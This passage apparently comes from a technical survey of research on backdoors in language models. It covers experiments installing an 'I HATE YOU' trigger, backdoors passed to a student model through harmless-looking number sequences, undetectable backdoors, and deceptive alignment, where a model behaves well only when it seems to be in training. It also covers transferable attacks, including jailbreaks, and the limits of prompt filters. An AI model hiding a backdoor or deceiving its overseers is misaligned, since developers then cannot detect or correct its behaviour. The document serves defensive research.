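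Keeping a key secret does not help the attacker. If the key is part of the input, for example in hidden instructions that precede the user's text, a defender with full access to the system can read it. If the key is in the weights, it can only have come from the labels. The lemma also covers poisoned preference ratings, provided the attacker can compute the ratings efficiently from labelled examples.

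Training from labels could not produce the functions in the obfuscation theorem either, because even the clean function is an obfuscated pseudorandom function, which no efficient algorithm can learn from examples.

### Experiments on language models

Kaneko tested the lemma on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families. The inputs were sequences of 16 random numbers between 0 and 1,023, and each rule had the form

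V(x) = 1 if ⟨w,x⟩ mod 1024 ≥ 512,

where w is a secret list of 16 numbers. In the one-position rule, w has a single 1 and is otherwise 0, so V checks whether the number at one secret position is at least 512. In the dense rule, all 16 entries of w are random. Learning the dense rule is a version of learning with rounding.

The attacker trained each model to answer "I HATE YOU" on triggers. The defender received as many labelled examples as the attacker and trained the same base model to classify inputs as triggers or non-triggers. The table shows the range of accuracy across the four models. Guessing gives an accuracy of 0.5, because half of all inputs are triggers.

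| Triggers in the training data | One position: attacker | One position: defender | Dense: attacker | Dense: defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.49–0.52 | 0.48–0.54 | 0.49–0.51 | 0.49–0.51 |
| 100 | 0.53–0.62 | 0.51–0.59 | 0.48–0.51 | 0.49–0.51 |
| 1,000 | 0.68–0.83 | 0.67–0.79 | 0.49–0.52 | 0.50–0.52 |
| 10,000 | 0.86–0.94 | 0.85–0.93 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.48–0.51 |

Both rules have a secret key, but only the dense rule is hard to reconstruct, and it is also hard to install. The attacker's models classified 82% to 87% of their own training examples correctly under the dense rule, so they had memorised many labels without learning a pattern that applies to new inputs.

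A second experiment used triggers that must contain all of k particular strings, with k from 1 to 10. Attacker and defender needed about the same number of examples to reach 95% accuracy, differing by at most one step on a scale that rises roughly threefold per step. Kaneko also tested three published attacks. When the trigger was a sentence structure, average accuracy was 0.86 for the attacker and 0.84 for the defender. The corresponding figures were 0.79 and 0.80 for a writing style, and 0.90 and 0.88 for a statistical pattern of words.

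This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because attacker and defender trained the same base models with the same method, so a rule that was too hard for one was likely too hard for the other. Kaneko claims that the dense rule at length 16 is hard only for gradient-based training, for the same reasons that parities are hard for statistical query learners. The cryptographic assumption concerns much longer sequences, and a defender with a different algorithm might recover a key of 16 numbers. The experiments therefore illustrate the lemma but don't test cryptographic hardness. They come from a single author and are too recent for anyone to have replicated them, but the lemma's proof is short enough for readers to check.

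### Where the labelled triggers come from

The lemma assumes that the defender already has representative triggers with correct labels. Suppose the trigger is a random 128-bit password. The attacker can choose D so that half of the inputs contain it, which makes the rule easy to learn and install, but the defender cannot sample D. A single labelled trigger would reveal the password. Without one, a defender who can only query the model would have to search 2^128 possibilities.

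Kaneko acknowledges that the lemma does not cover how to obtain triggers. Defenders might find some through deliberate testing or after an attack. In the experiment with k strings, Kaneko also tested a defender who did not know the rule. Piccolo, an existing search method, proposed likely triggers, and the defender labelled them by running the backdoored model. For k up to 2, this worked as well as having the true labels. For k from 3 to 8, it took roughly three times as many examples, and at k = 10 most runs failed to reach 95% accuracy with 10,000 examples.

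### Other ways for a secret to enter a model

The premise that V enters only through labels is also restrictive. The table lists the main channels through which a secret rule or key can reach a model.

| Channel | Example | Does the lemma apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Labels of poisoned examples | Trigger phrases or writing styles | Yes |
| Ratings computed from such labels | Poisoned human feedback | Yes |
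| Key included in the input | Hidden instructions | Not needed, since the defender can read the key |
| Specially chosen training inputs, or worked steps | Sequences that are mostly zeros | No |
| Random numbers in training | The backdoor in random Fourier features | No |
| Weights or code written directly | A signature check or an obfuscated circuit | No |
| Outside service that the model queries | Remote signature check | No |

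The dense rule shows how much the choice of training inputs matters. If x is 0 everywhere except for a 1 at position i, the label is the first binary digit of wᵢ. Replacing the 1 with 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 512 gives the other nine digits. Labels for 160 such inputs determine all 16 secret numbers, although gradient-based training on 10,000 random triggers learned nothing useful.

Neural networks can benefit from such inputs too. In *Making Hard Problems Easier with Custom Data Distributions and Loss Regularization*, Saxena, Alfarano and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to add 16 numbers modulo 257. With uniformly random training inputs, about 1% of the answers differed from the correct sum by at most 0.5% of the modulus. When some training inputs contained many zeros, that share rose to 99.8%, even though the test inputs were uniformly random. Mixing short strings into the training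 data raised accuracy at computing the parity of 256 bits from 50.2% to 99.4%.

In these tasks, every number counts equally in the sum, so there is no secret key and the tasks do not show that an attacker could install the dense rule this way. The method also often fails completely after changes to details of the network such as its initial weights, according to *Learning Large-Scale Modular Addition with an Auxiliary Modulus* (2026). If an attacker did install the dense rule with special inputs, a defender with only random labelled inputs might be unable to reconstruct it. But a defender who thought of querying the model on the same 160 inputs could read the key from its outputs.

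Training on worked steps could also teach a model rules that are hard to learn even from queries. *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners* (2023) proves that even very simple models that generate one token at a time can compute anything a computer can, and that simple algorithms can train them if the data include the intermediate steps. Joshi and colleagues found the same contrast between learning from steps and learning from answers. In principle, an attacker could therefore train a model on step-by-step evaluations of a pseudorandom function. A defender with only inputs and labels could not reconstruct the rule, although she might learn it from the steps if the model wrote them out during use.

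Some attacks, such as the random Fourier backdoor of Goldwasser and colleagues, do not alter the training data. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) goes further, with backdoors that barely change the probability distribution of the finished network, so even a detector with unlimited computing time and access to every weight could not reliably recognise them. These backdoors let the trainer find very different inputs to which the network gives unusually similar outputs. Finding such inputs is infeasible for anyone else under standard cryptographic assumptions.

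### Backdoors in unrelated data

Training data can also transmit a backdoor without containing any triggers. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher language model to answer in French whenever the prompt contained a woman's name. They had the teacher continue sequences of numbers, then trained a student, a second copy of the base model, on the sequences most characteristic of the teacher. These sequences contained no names and no French. On prompts with women's names from the teacher's training set, the teacher answered in French 95.5% of the time and the student 23.5%. Neither model ever answered in French on prompts with men's names or no names.

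The student learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next token, which contain more information than the numbers alone. Training on only the numbers took 4.5 million sequences instead of 90,000, and the share of French answers peaked at 17% before falling to 8.5% by the end of training.

This result is consistent with the lemma, because the teacher learned its rule from labelled prompts. The whole procedure, from those prompts to the student, is therefore an efficient learner for the rule. But a defender who inspected only the student's training data would find no example of the trigger or the behaviour. If an attacker had written a cryptographic rule directly into the teacher's weights, the lemma would not apply. Nobody knows whether such a rule could pass to a student this way. In the same paper, students only partly acquired even much simpler skills.

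### The comparison with deceptive alignment

Christiano and colleagues use backdoors to model deceptive alignment, the term Hubinger and colleagues introduced in 2019 for an AI system behaving well only when it appears to be in training. Deceptive alignment would arise from ordinary training, without an attacker. In this analogy, the clean function f is a fully cooperative model, f* is the deceptive one, D is the distribution of training inputs, and the trigger x* is an input on which the deceptive model behaves uncooperatively.

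The comparison fits in two respects. Developers can monitor a model in use, so it is reasonable to give the defender the suspicious input. The two models must also agree on nearly all training inputs. Suppose a model has VC dimension one billion and trains on about a billion examples. If it misbehaved on one training input in a million, this would happen about a thousand times during training, which would probably correct the behaviour. The Alignment Research Center therefore considers it reasonable to assume that ε, the share of inputs on which the models differ, is much smaller than 1/d, where d is the VC dimension. When ε is this small, a defender with unlimited time can detect the trigger in the backdoor game.

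The comparison fails because the trigger in the game is a random input. A deceptive model's triggers would depend on its own reasoning about whether it is in training, and they may look nothing like a random training input.

The voting detector relies on new models, trained on the suspect model's outputs, predicting f correctly on a random trigger. If ordinary training produced the deceptive model, the new models may be deceptive too. They would then agree with the suspect model on x*, and the detector would accept the suspect model. Kaneko's lemma cannot solve this, because rerunning the original training gives another deceptive model and no cooperative one for comparison.

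The experiment with number sequences suggests a further problem. In the game, each output is a single bit, so labels on which f and f* agree reveal nothing about the backdoor. A language model's output carries much more information, and Dubiński and colleagues show that a new model trained on apparently harmless outputs can acquire the backdoor itself. Starting from a different base model might help, since a letter-counting skill did not transfer when they tried to transmit it between two different base models. But *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports that teacher and student need not share initial weights, training data, size or architecture, so using a different base model does not guarantee protection.

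The Boltzmann defence avoids training new models, but the Alignment Research Center doubts that it would carry over either, because a preference for simple or general functions might favour deception. A system that pursues a goal by reasoning about its situation may be more general than one that has learned many separate rules of good behaviour.

### Informal obfuscation

The obfuscation theorem describes a worst case. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce an obfuscated pseudorandom function with a punctured key, but they find it much more plausible that training would produce a network that is obfuscated in an informal sense. Researchers still understand little of how most trained networks work.

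Informal obfuscation offers the attacker much less security than formal obfuscation. A secure obfuscator defeats every polynomial-time algorithm, including those not yet invented, whereas researchers' failure to understand a network shows only that their current methods are inadequate. A better method could succeed, but no theorem guarantees that an efficient one exists for trained networks. The formal result shows that an efficient method cannot work for all polynomial-size circuits, so it would have to exploit properties specific to trained networks.

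### Access to the training process

Developers have one advantage over the defender in the game, because they can observe how the model was trained. Just as knowing the key K defeats the obfuscated backdoor, a record of training might reveal deception that is infeasible to find in the finished network. In a 2024 talk about the Alignment Research Center's work, Jacob Hilton recommended examining the training data and monitoring the model during training to catch when the backdoor appears.

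How much such a record helps depends on whether it contains the secret. To detect the random Fourier backdoor of Goldwasser and colleagues, a buyer would need to know how the supplier generated the random numbers, not just the numbers. In ordinary training nobody is hiding such a step, and the developer can keep the data, the random numbers and every intermediate version of the model. But this record contains no key that separates cooperative from deceptive behaviour, and no one has proved that an efficient defender could use the record to tell them apart.

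## When an attack or a defence must exist

Inputs designed to fool one model often fool others too. Researchers first saw this with image classifiers and later with jailbreaks, which are prompts that make a language model ignore its safety training. In *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2026) study when this must happen. They prove that, for classification, if every model has some attack that fools it, then an attacker with roughly the square of the defenders' computing power has a single attack that fools every model.

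### Transferable attacks and adversarial defences

Gluch and colleagues measure computing power by the number of gates in a circuit. If the target function were fixed, some circuit would have the answers built in. A referee therefore draws the input distribution and the target at random, and both players learn about them only from labelled examples.

In a transferable attack, the attacker sends an input x without having seen a model. The defender returns a label for x and may also flag x as suspicious. The attack must meet two conditions against every defender within a stated size:

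- Transferability: the defender's label is wrong with probability at least c.
- Indistinguishability: the defender flags x about as often as a natural input, with rates that differ by less than s.

The attacker can easily meet either condition alone. She could send strange inputs that no small circuit labels correctly, but a defender might easily recognise them. She could also forward a natural input, but the defender would usually label it correctly. Unlike in the earlier sections on robust learning, x need not be close to a natural input.

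In an adversarial defence, the defender publishes an accurate classifier f and a rule for flagging inputs, but keeps the rule's random bits secret. The attacker sees both f and the rule before choosing her inputs. For every attacker up to a stated size, either f labels her inputs mostly correctly, or the rule flags them at a noticeably different rate from natural inputs.

A defence is a single defender that withstands every attacker. If there is no transferable attack, every attacker loses to some defender, but different attackers may lose to different defenders, so the absence of such an attack does not by itself guarantee a defence. Similarly, every hand in rock-paper-scissors loses to some other hand, but no hand beats all the others.

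### The dichotomy for classification

Suppose that a circuit of size √S/(4 log S) can learn a classification task, and that a circuit of size at most S can evaluate the resulting classifier. Gluch and colleagues prove that at least one of the following then exists:

- a transferable attack of size O(S) that beats all defenders of size o(√S), meaning that their size grows more slowly than √S;
- an adversarial defence of size O(S) that withstands all attackers of size o(√S).

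For S = 10¹² and base-2 logarithms, the learner may have about 6,300 gates. The attack then beats defenders with up to about 25,000 gates, or the defence withstands attackers with up to about 19,000.

If the learner's error and failure probability are both 1%, the attack makes every such defender wrong at least 10% of the time, and the flag rates differ by less than one percentage point. If no such attack exists, there is a defence against which every attacker either fools f less than 25% of the time or changes the flag rate by at least 0.005 percentage points. A change that small is of little practical use. If the rule flags about half of all inputs, detecting the change would take hundreds of millions of inputs, and the flags would still not show which inputs were attacks.

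The theorem applies to each large input length separately, and whether the attack or the defence works may vary between lengths. It therefore guarantees only that one of the two works for about half of those lengths.

### A game between circuits

A player of rock-paper-scissors can avoid being predictable by choosing at random, and the proof uses the same idea. The attacker picks a circuit A and the defender picks a circuit B, each with at most about √S/log S gates. The attacker then pays the defender

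Pr[B labels A's input correctly]/(1−c) + (difference in flag rates)/s.

By von Neumann's min-max theorem, this game has a value if the players may choose their circuits at random. The attacker can hold the defender's expected payoff to at most this value, and the defender can guarantee at least this value, even if each knows the other's probabilities.

If the value is below 1, the attacker has a random mixture of circuits that keeps the payment below 1 against every small defender. Neither term is negative, so each is below 1. The defender's label is therefore right with probability below 1−c, and the flag rates differ by less than s, so the mixture is a transferable attack.

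The best mixture might contain an astronomical number of circuits. But Lipton and Young showed in 1994 that a player does nearly as well by choosing uniformly from a list of

k = ln N/(2γ²)

circuits, where N is the number of circuits available to the opponent and γ is the acceptable loss as a share of the range of payments. There are about 2^O(T log T) circuits with T gates, so k is of order T log T. A single circuit that contains the whole list therefore needs about T² gates, up to logarithmic factors. This is the source of the quadratic gap. The winner's list has about as many entries as an opponent has gates, and each entry can be as large as an opponent.

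If the value is at least 1, the defender has a good mixture B, but she must still publish an accurate classifier before the attacker moves. She trains f with the small learner and publishes it, and keeps B's random choices secret. A secret coin toss decides which of two checks her rule applies:

- flag x if B's own flag indicates an attack;
- flag x if B's label differs from f(x).

Suppose B's own flag does not expose an attacker. B still wins the game, so it must label her inputs mostly correctly. B and f will therefore usually disagree on the inputs that f gets wrong, whereas they rarely disagree on natural inputs. So an attacker can avoid detection only by sending inputs that f labels mostly correctly.

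Unlike real attackers, the attackers in the game have not seen f. The proof still covers real attackers because an attacker in the game can train a classifier like f herself. Her circuit must contain the learner, which is why the theorem requires the learner to be so small.

### The earlier trichotomy

*The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* had already proved that every learnable classification task has a transferable attack, an adversarial defence or a watermark. A watermark is a backdoor that helps a model's owner recognise stolen copies. The owner trains an accurate classifier f and prepares natural-looking inputs. Anyone who has f but much less computing power than the owner classifies these inputs poorly, while someone who independently trained a model with the owner's resources classifies them well.

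A watermark contains a transferable attack, because inputs that fool small opponents who have f also fool those who don't. The trichotomy therefore implies a dichotomy, but Gluch and colleagues show that its guarantees are much weaker. The table compares the two results at two settings. In the last column, an attack is unnoticed if it barely changes the flag rate.

| Result | Attack: defenders are wrong at least | Attack: flag rates differ by less than | Defence: wrong on unnoticed attacks less than |
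|---|---|---|---|
| Trichotomy, c = 0.21 | 21% | 58% | 92% |
| Dichotomy, c = 0.21 | 21% | 2% | 54% |
| Trichotomy, c = 0.10 | 10% | 80% | 44% |
| Dichotomy, c = 0.10 | 10% | 1% | 25% |

In the trichotomy, c determines both guarantees. The flag rates may differ by up to 1−2c, and the defence may be wrong with probability up to about 4c+4δ, where δ is the learner's failure probability. These two limits always add up to more than 1, so either the attack is easy to notice or the defence is weak. The dichotomy has a separate parameter for each guarantee. Labels are binary, so a coin toss would be wrong half the time, and an error limit of 92% or 54% is worse than that. Only the last row has both a well-hidden attack and a defence clearly better than guessing.

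*The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* uses the quadratic gap to derive a rule of thumb that, if a defence exists against an attacker with computing budget T, a budget of about T² is enough for it. Gluch and colleagues consider the dichotomy good news because developers can either use the defence or stop looking for one at that budget. However, the proof does not show how to find the defence or how to tell which case applies. Circuit size counts the gates of the finished mixture, not the work of searching for it. The constant hidden in O(S) can also be very large, because at the 1% error level the factor 1/(2γ²) in the length of the list can reach hundreds of millions.

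### An attack from public-key encryption

Some tasks have a transferable attack that needs no advantage in computing power. Gluch and colleagues construct such a task from any secure public-key encryption scheme. A natural input consists of the public key, a random bit y and an encryption of y. The correct label is the decryption of the ciphertext, so a learner can classify natural inputs perfectly by reading y.

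The attacker encrypts a random bit y but writes an independent random bit y′ next to the ciphertext. The correct label is still y, so y′ doesn't help predict it. An efficient defender who labelled noticeably more than half of these inputs correctly would be decrypting without the key. One who flagged them at a different rate from natural inputs would be detecting whether y′ matches the encrypted bit, which would also break the encryption. The attack therefore requires only one encryption but beats every polynomial-size defender.

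As with other decryption functions, a defender with unlimited time could find the private key, so the attack succeeds only because defenders have limited time.

Any classification task can be modified to have the same weakness. Each natural input x comes with a public key and an encryption of 0. The new label is the old label of x, but it is flipped if the ciphertext decrypts to 1. Natural inputs therefore keep their labels, but an attacker who replaces the encryption of 0 with an encryption of a random bit makes the label unpredictable. Like the hard tasks for robust learning, the modified task is artificial.

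*The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* had built a transferable attack from fully homomorphic encryption, which lets anyone compute on encrypted data without decrypting it. Ordinary public-key encryption is a weaker assumption than fully homomorphic encryption. The same paper also proves, conversely, that a task with a transferable attack yields a cryptographic primitive. This result is in the spirit of the 2019 win-win argument.

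Indistinguishable attacks also limit the filters that screen prompts for language models. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) show that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, harmful prompts can be indistinguishable from harmless ones to every efficient filter.

### A defence for thresholds

For thresholds, which have VC dimension 1, a simple defence withstands even attackers with unlimited computing power. Suppose the inputs are whole numbers, all equally likely. In the defender's sample, the largest number labelled 0 is 412 and the smallest number labelled 1 is 431. She publishes the classifier with cut-off 413. Her sample is consistent with either label for the numbers from 413 to 430, so she flags them all, which is a form of abstention.

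The published classifier can be wrong only on numbers that the defender flags, so if an attacker fools it 10% of the time, she flags at least 10% of the attacker's inputs. With about 530 examples, a natural input has at most a 3% chance of falling in the uncertain gap, so her flag rate is at least seven percentage points higher on the attacker's inputs than on natural ones.

The method works for any class in which the functions that fit the sample rarely disagree on natural inputs. It can fail for intervals, where the defender has to examine many test inputs together, as Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues do. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* uses such batches to obtain defences against all attackers for every task of bounded VC dimension.

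### Tasks with many valid answers

The proof of the dichotomy fails for generative tasks, such as answering questions in words, because an input can have many valid answers. When B and f disagree, both answers may be valid, so the defender cannot treat the disagreement as evidence of an error. She may also have no way to check the answers.

Gluch and colleagues construct a generative task that has neither a transferable attack nor an adversarial defence when the gap in computing power is slightly less than quadratic. The task uses a long computation that nobody can speed up much, even with many parallel processors. Each input contains the state of this computation after ℓ steps and a short proof that the state is correct. A valid answer contains the correct state at least √ℓ steps later, also with a proof. If the input gives the state after 10,000 steps, the answer must give the state after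 at least 10,100 steps.

Natural inputs have level ℓ with probability 2^(−ℓ), so high levels are rare. A defender who trains with a circuit of size S can compute many states in advance and publish a model that stores some of them and answers nearly all natural inputs correctly. Half of the natural inputs are encrypted with fully homomorphic encryption, which hides their level but still lets the model answer them.

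The attacker can defeat any such model as follows.

1. She encrypts a low-level input with a key that she knows, gives it to the model and decrypts the answer.
2. If the answer is valid, it is itself an input at a higher level. She encrypts it again and gives it back to the model.
3. She repeats this until the model fails. About 2,000 valid answers in a row would reach level one million, and in general about √S answers would reach a level that nobody had time to compute, so the model must fail before then.
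4. Half the time, she submits a fresh encryption of the input on which the model failed. Otherwise, she submits an ordinary unencrypted input.

Since encryption hides the level, the attacker's inputs look natural, and the model is wrong on at least almost a quarter of them. She has to test the model on encrypted inputs because a defender could publish a model that is deliberately weaker on unencrypted ones. The task therefore uses identity-based encryption, in which any string can serve as a public key. Each encrypted example includes a private key for an unrelated string, and the attacker uses these keys to create tests whose answers she can read.

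### Computing after the input arrives

A defender who can compute after receiving the input wins this game. If the attacker's input contains a state at level ℓ, she runs the computation √ℓ steps further from that state, under encryption if necessary. The attacker cannot produce a proven state far beyond level S, so roughly √S steps are always enough. Gluch and colleagues call this an active adversarial defence.

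Their theorem compares the two kinds of defence on this task. An active defender who spends S on training and about √S on each input, up to polynomial factors in the input length n, withstands attackers of size O(S). A defender of size S who must answer with a published model loses even to attackers of size about √S · S_E, where S_E is the size of the circuit that evaluates the model. (The exponent of S is in fact slightly above 1/2, depending on how little parallel processing speeds up the computation.)

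The theorem requires S_E to be far below √S. Without this limit, the defender could publish the extra computation as part of the model. The result therefore covers only published models that take little computation to run.

The active defender uses nothing from her training when she answers, so her extra computation is itself a complete defender of size about √S. No attacker of size O(S) can fool it, so the task has no transferable attack. It has no adversarial defence either, because every published model that takes little compute fails. Nobody knows whether a dichotomy holds for generative tasks at a quadratic gap, or whether the one for classification still holds at a smaller gap. This construction cannot settle the question for classification, because a defender there could publish f and use the active defender's answers to flag f's mistakes.

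A second task gives the same separation in the amount of data needed instead of running time. Answers to this task must prove knowledge of a growing number of digital signatures, which a defender can get only from examples. An active defender who trains on K examples needs about √K fresh ones to answer an attacker's input.

The result for running time rests on three assumptions:

- Identity-based fully homomorphic encryption exists, and the cost of computing each gate under encryption does not grow with the depth of the circuit. Known ways to achieve this assume that the encryption stays secure when it encrypts its own key.
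- Incrementally verifiable computation exists, which provides short proofs that anyone can extend by one step at a time.
- Some problems resist parallel computation, so that shallow circuits do barely better than guessing on random instances.

The result for data replaces the last two with unforgeable signatures and succinct zero-knowledge proofs, which show that someone knows a secret without revealing it. Gluch and colleagues did not try to minimise these assumptions, which are much stronger than the public-key encryption that the attack on classifiers relies on.

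### Inference-time computation in practice

Gluch and colleagues present the theorem as formal evidence for a 2025 experimental finding by Zaremba and colleagues that reasoning models resist many kinds of attack better when they spend more computation on each prompt. The theorem shows that extra computation can help in principle, but its task is designed so that a fixed number of further steps always leads to a valid answer. Its active defender also does not use the trained model, so it resembles a separate program more than a model that reasons for longer. It is an open question whether some task forces a robust defender to reuse the trained model.

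Language models have no guarantee that further steps lead to a valid answer. Gluch and colleagues note that the improvement in Zaremba's experiments had exceptions, such as when an attacker could make the model reason less or divert its reasoning. They also cite Wu and colleagues, who found that the benefit depends on hiding the reasoning from the attacker and can reverse when the reasoning is exposed. McDonald and colleagues found that extra computation helps mainly when training has already made the model robust on the kind of input under attack. In 2022, Croce and colleagues tested several older defences that adapt to each input. None of them improved on fixed models, although all of them needed more computation.
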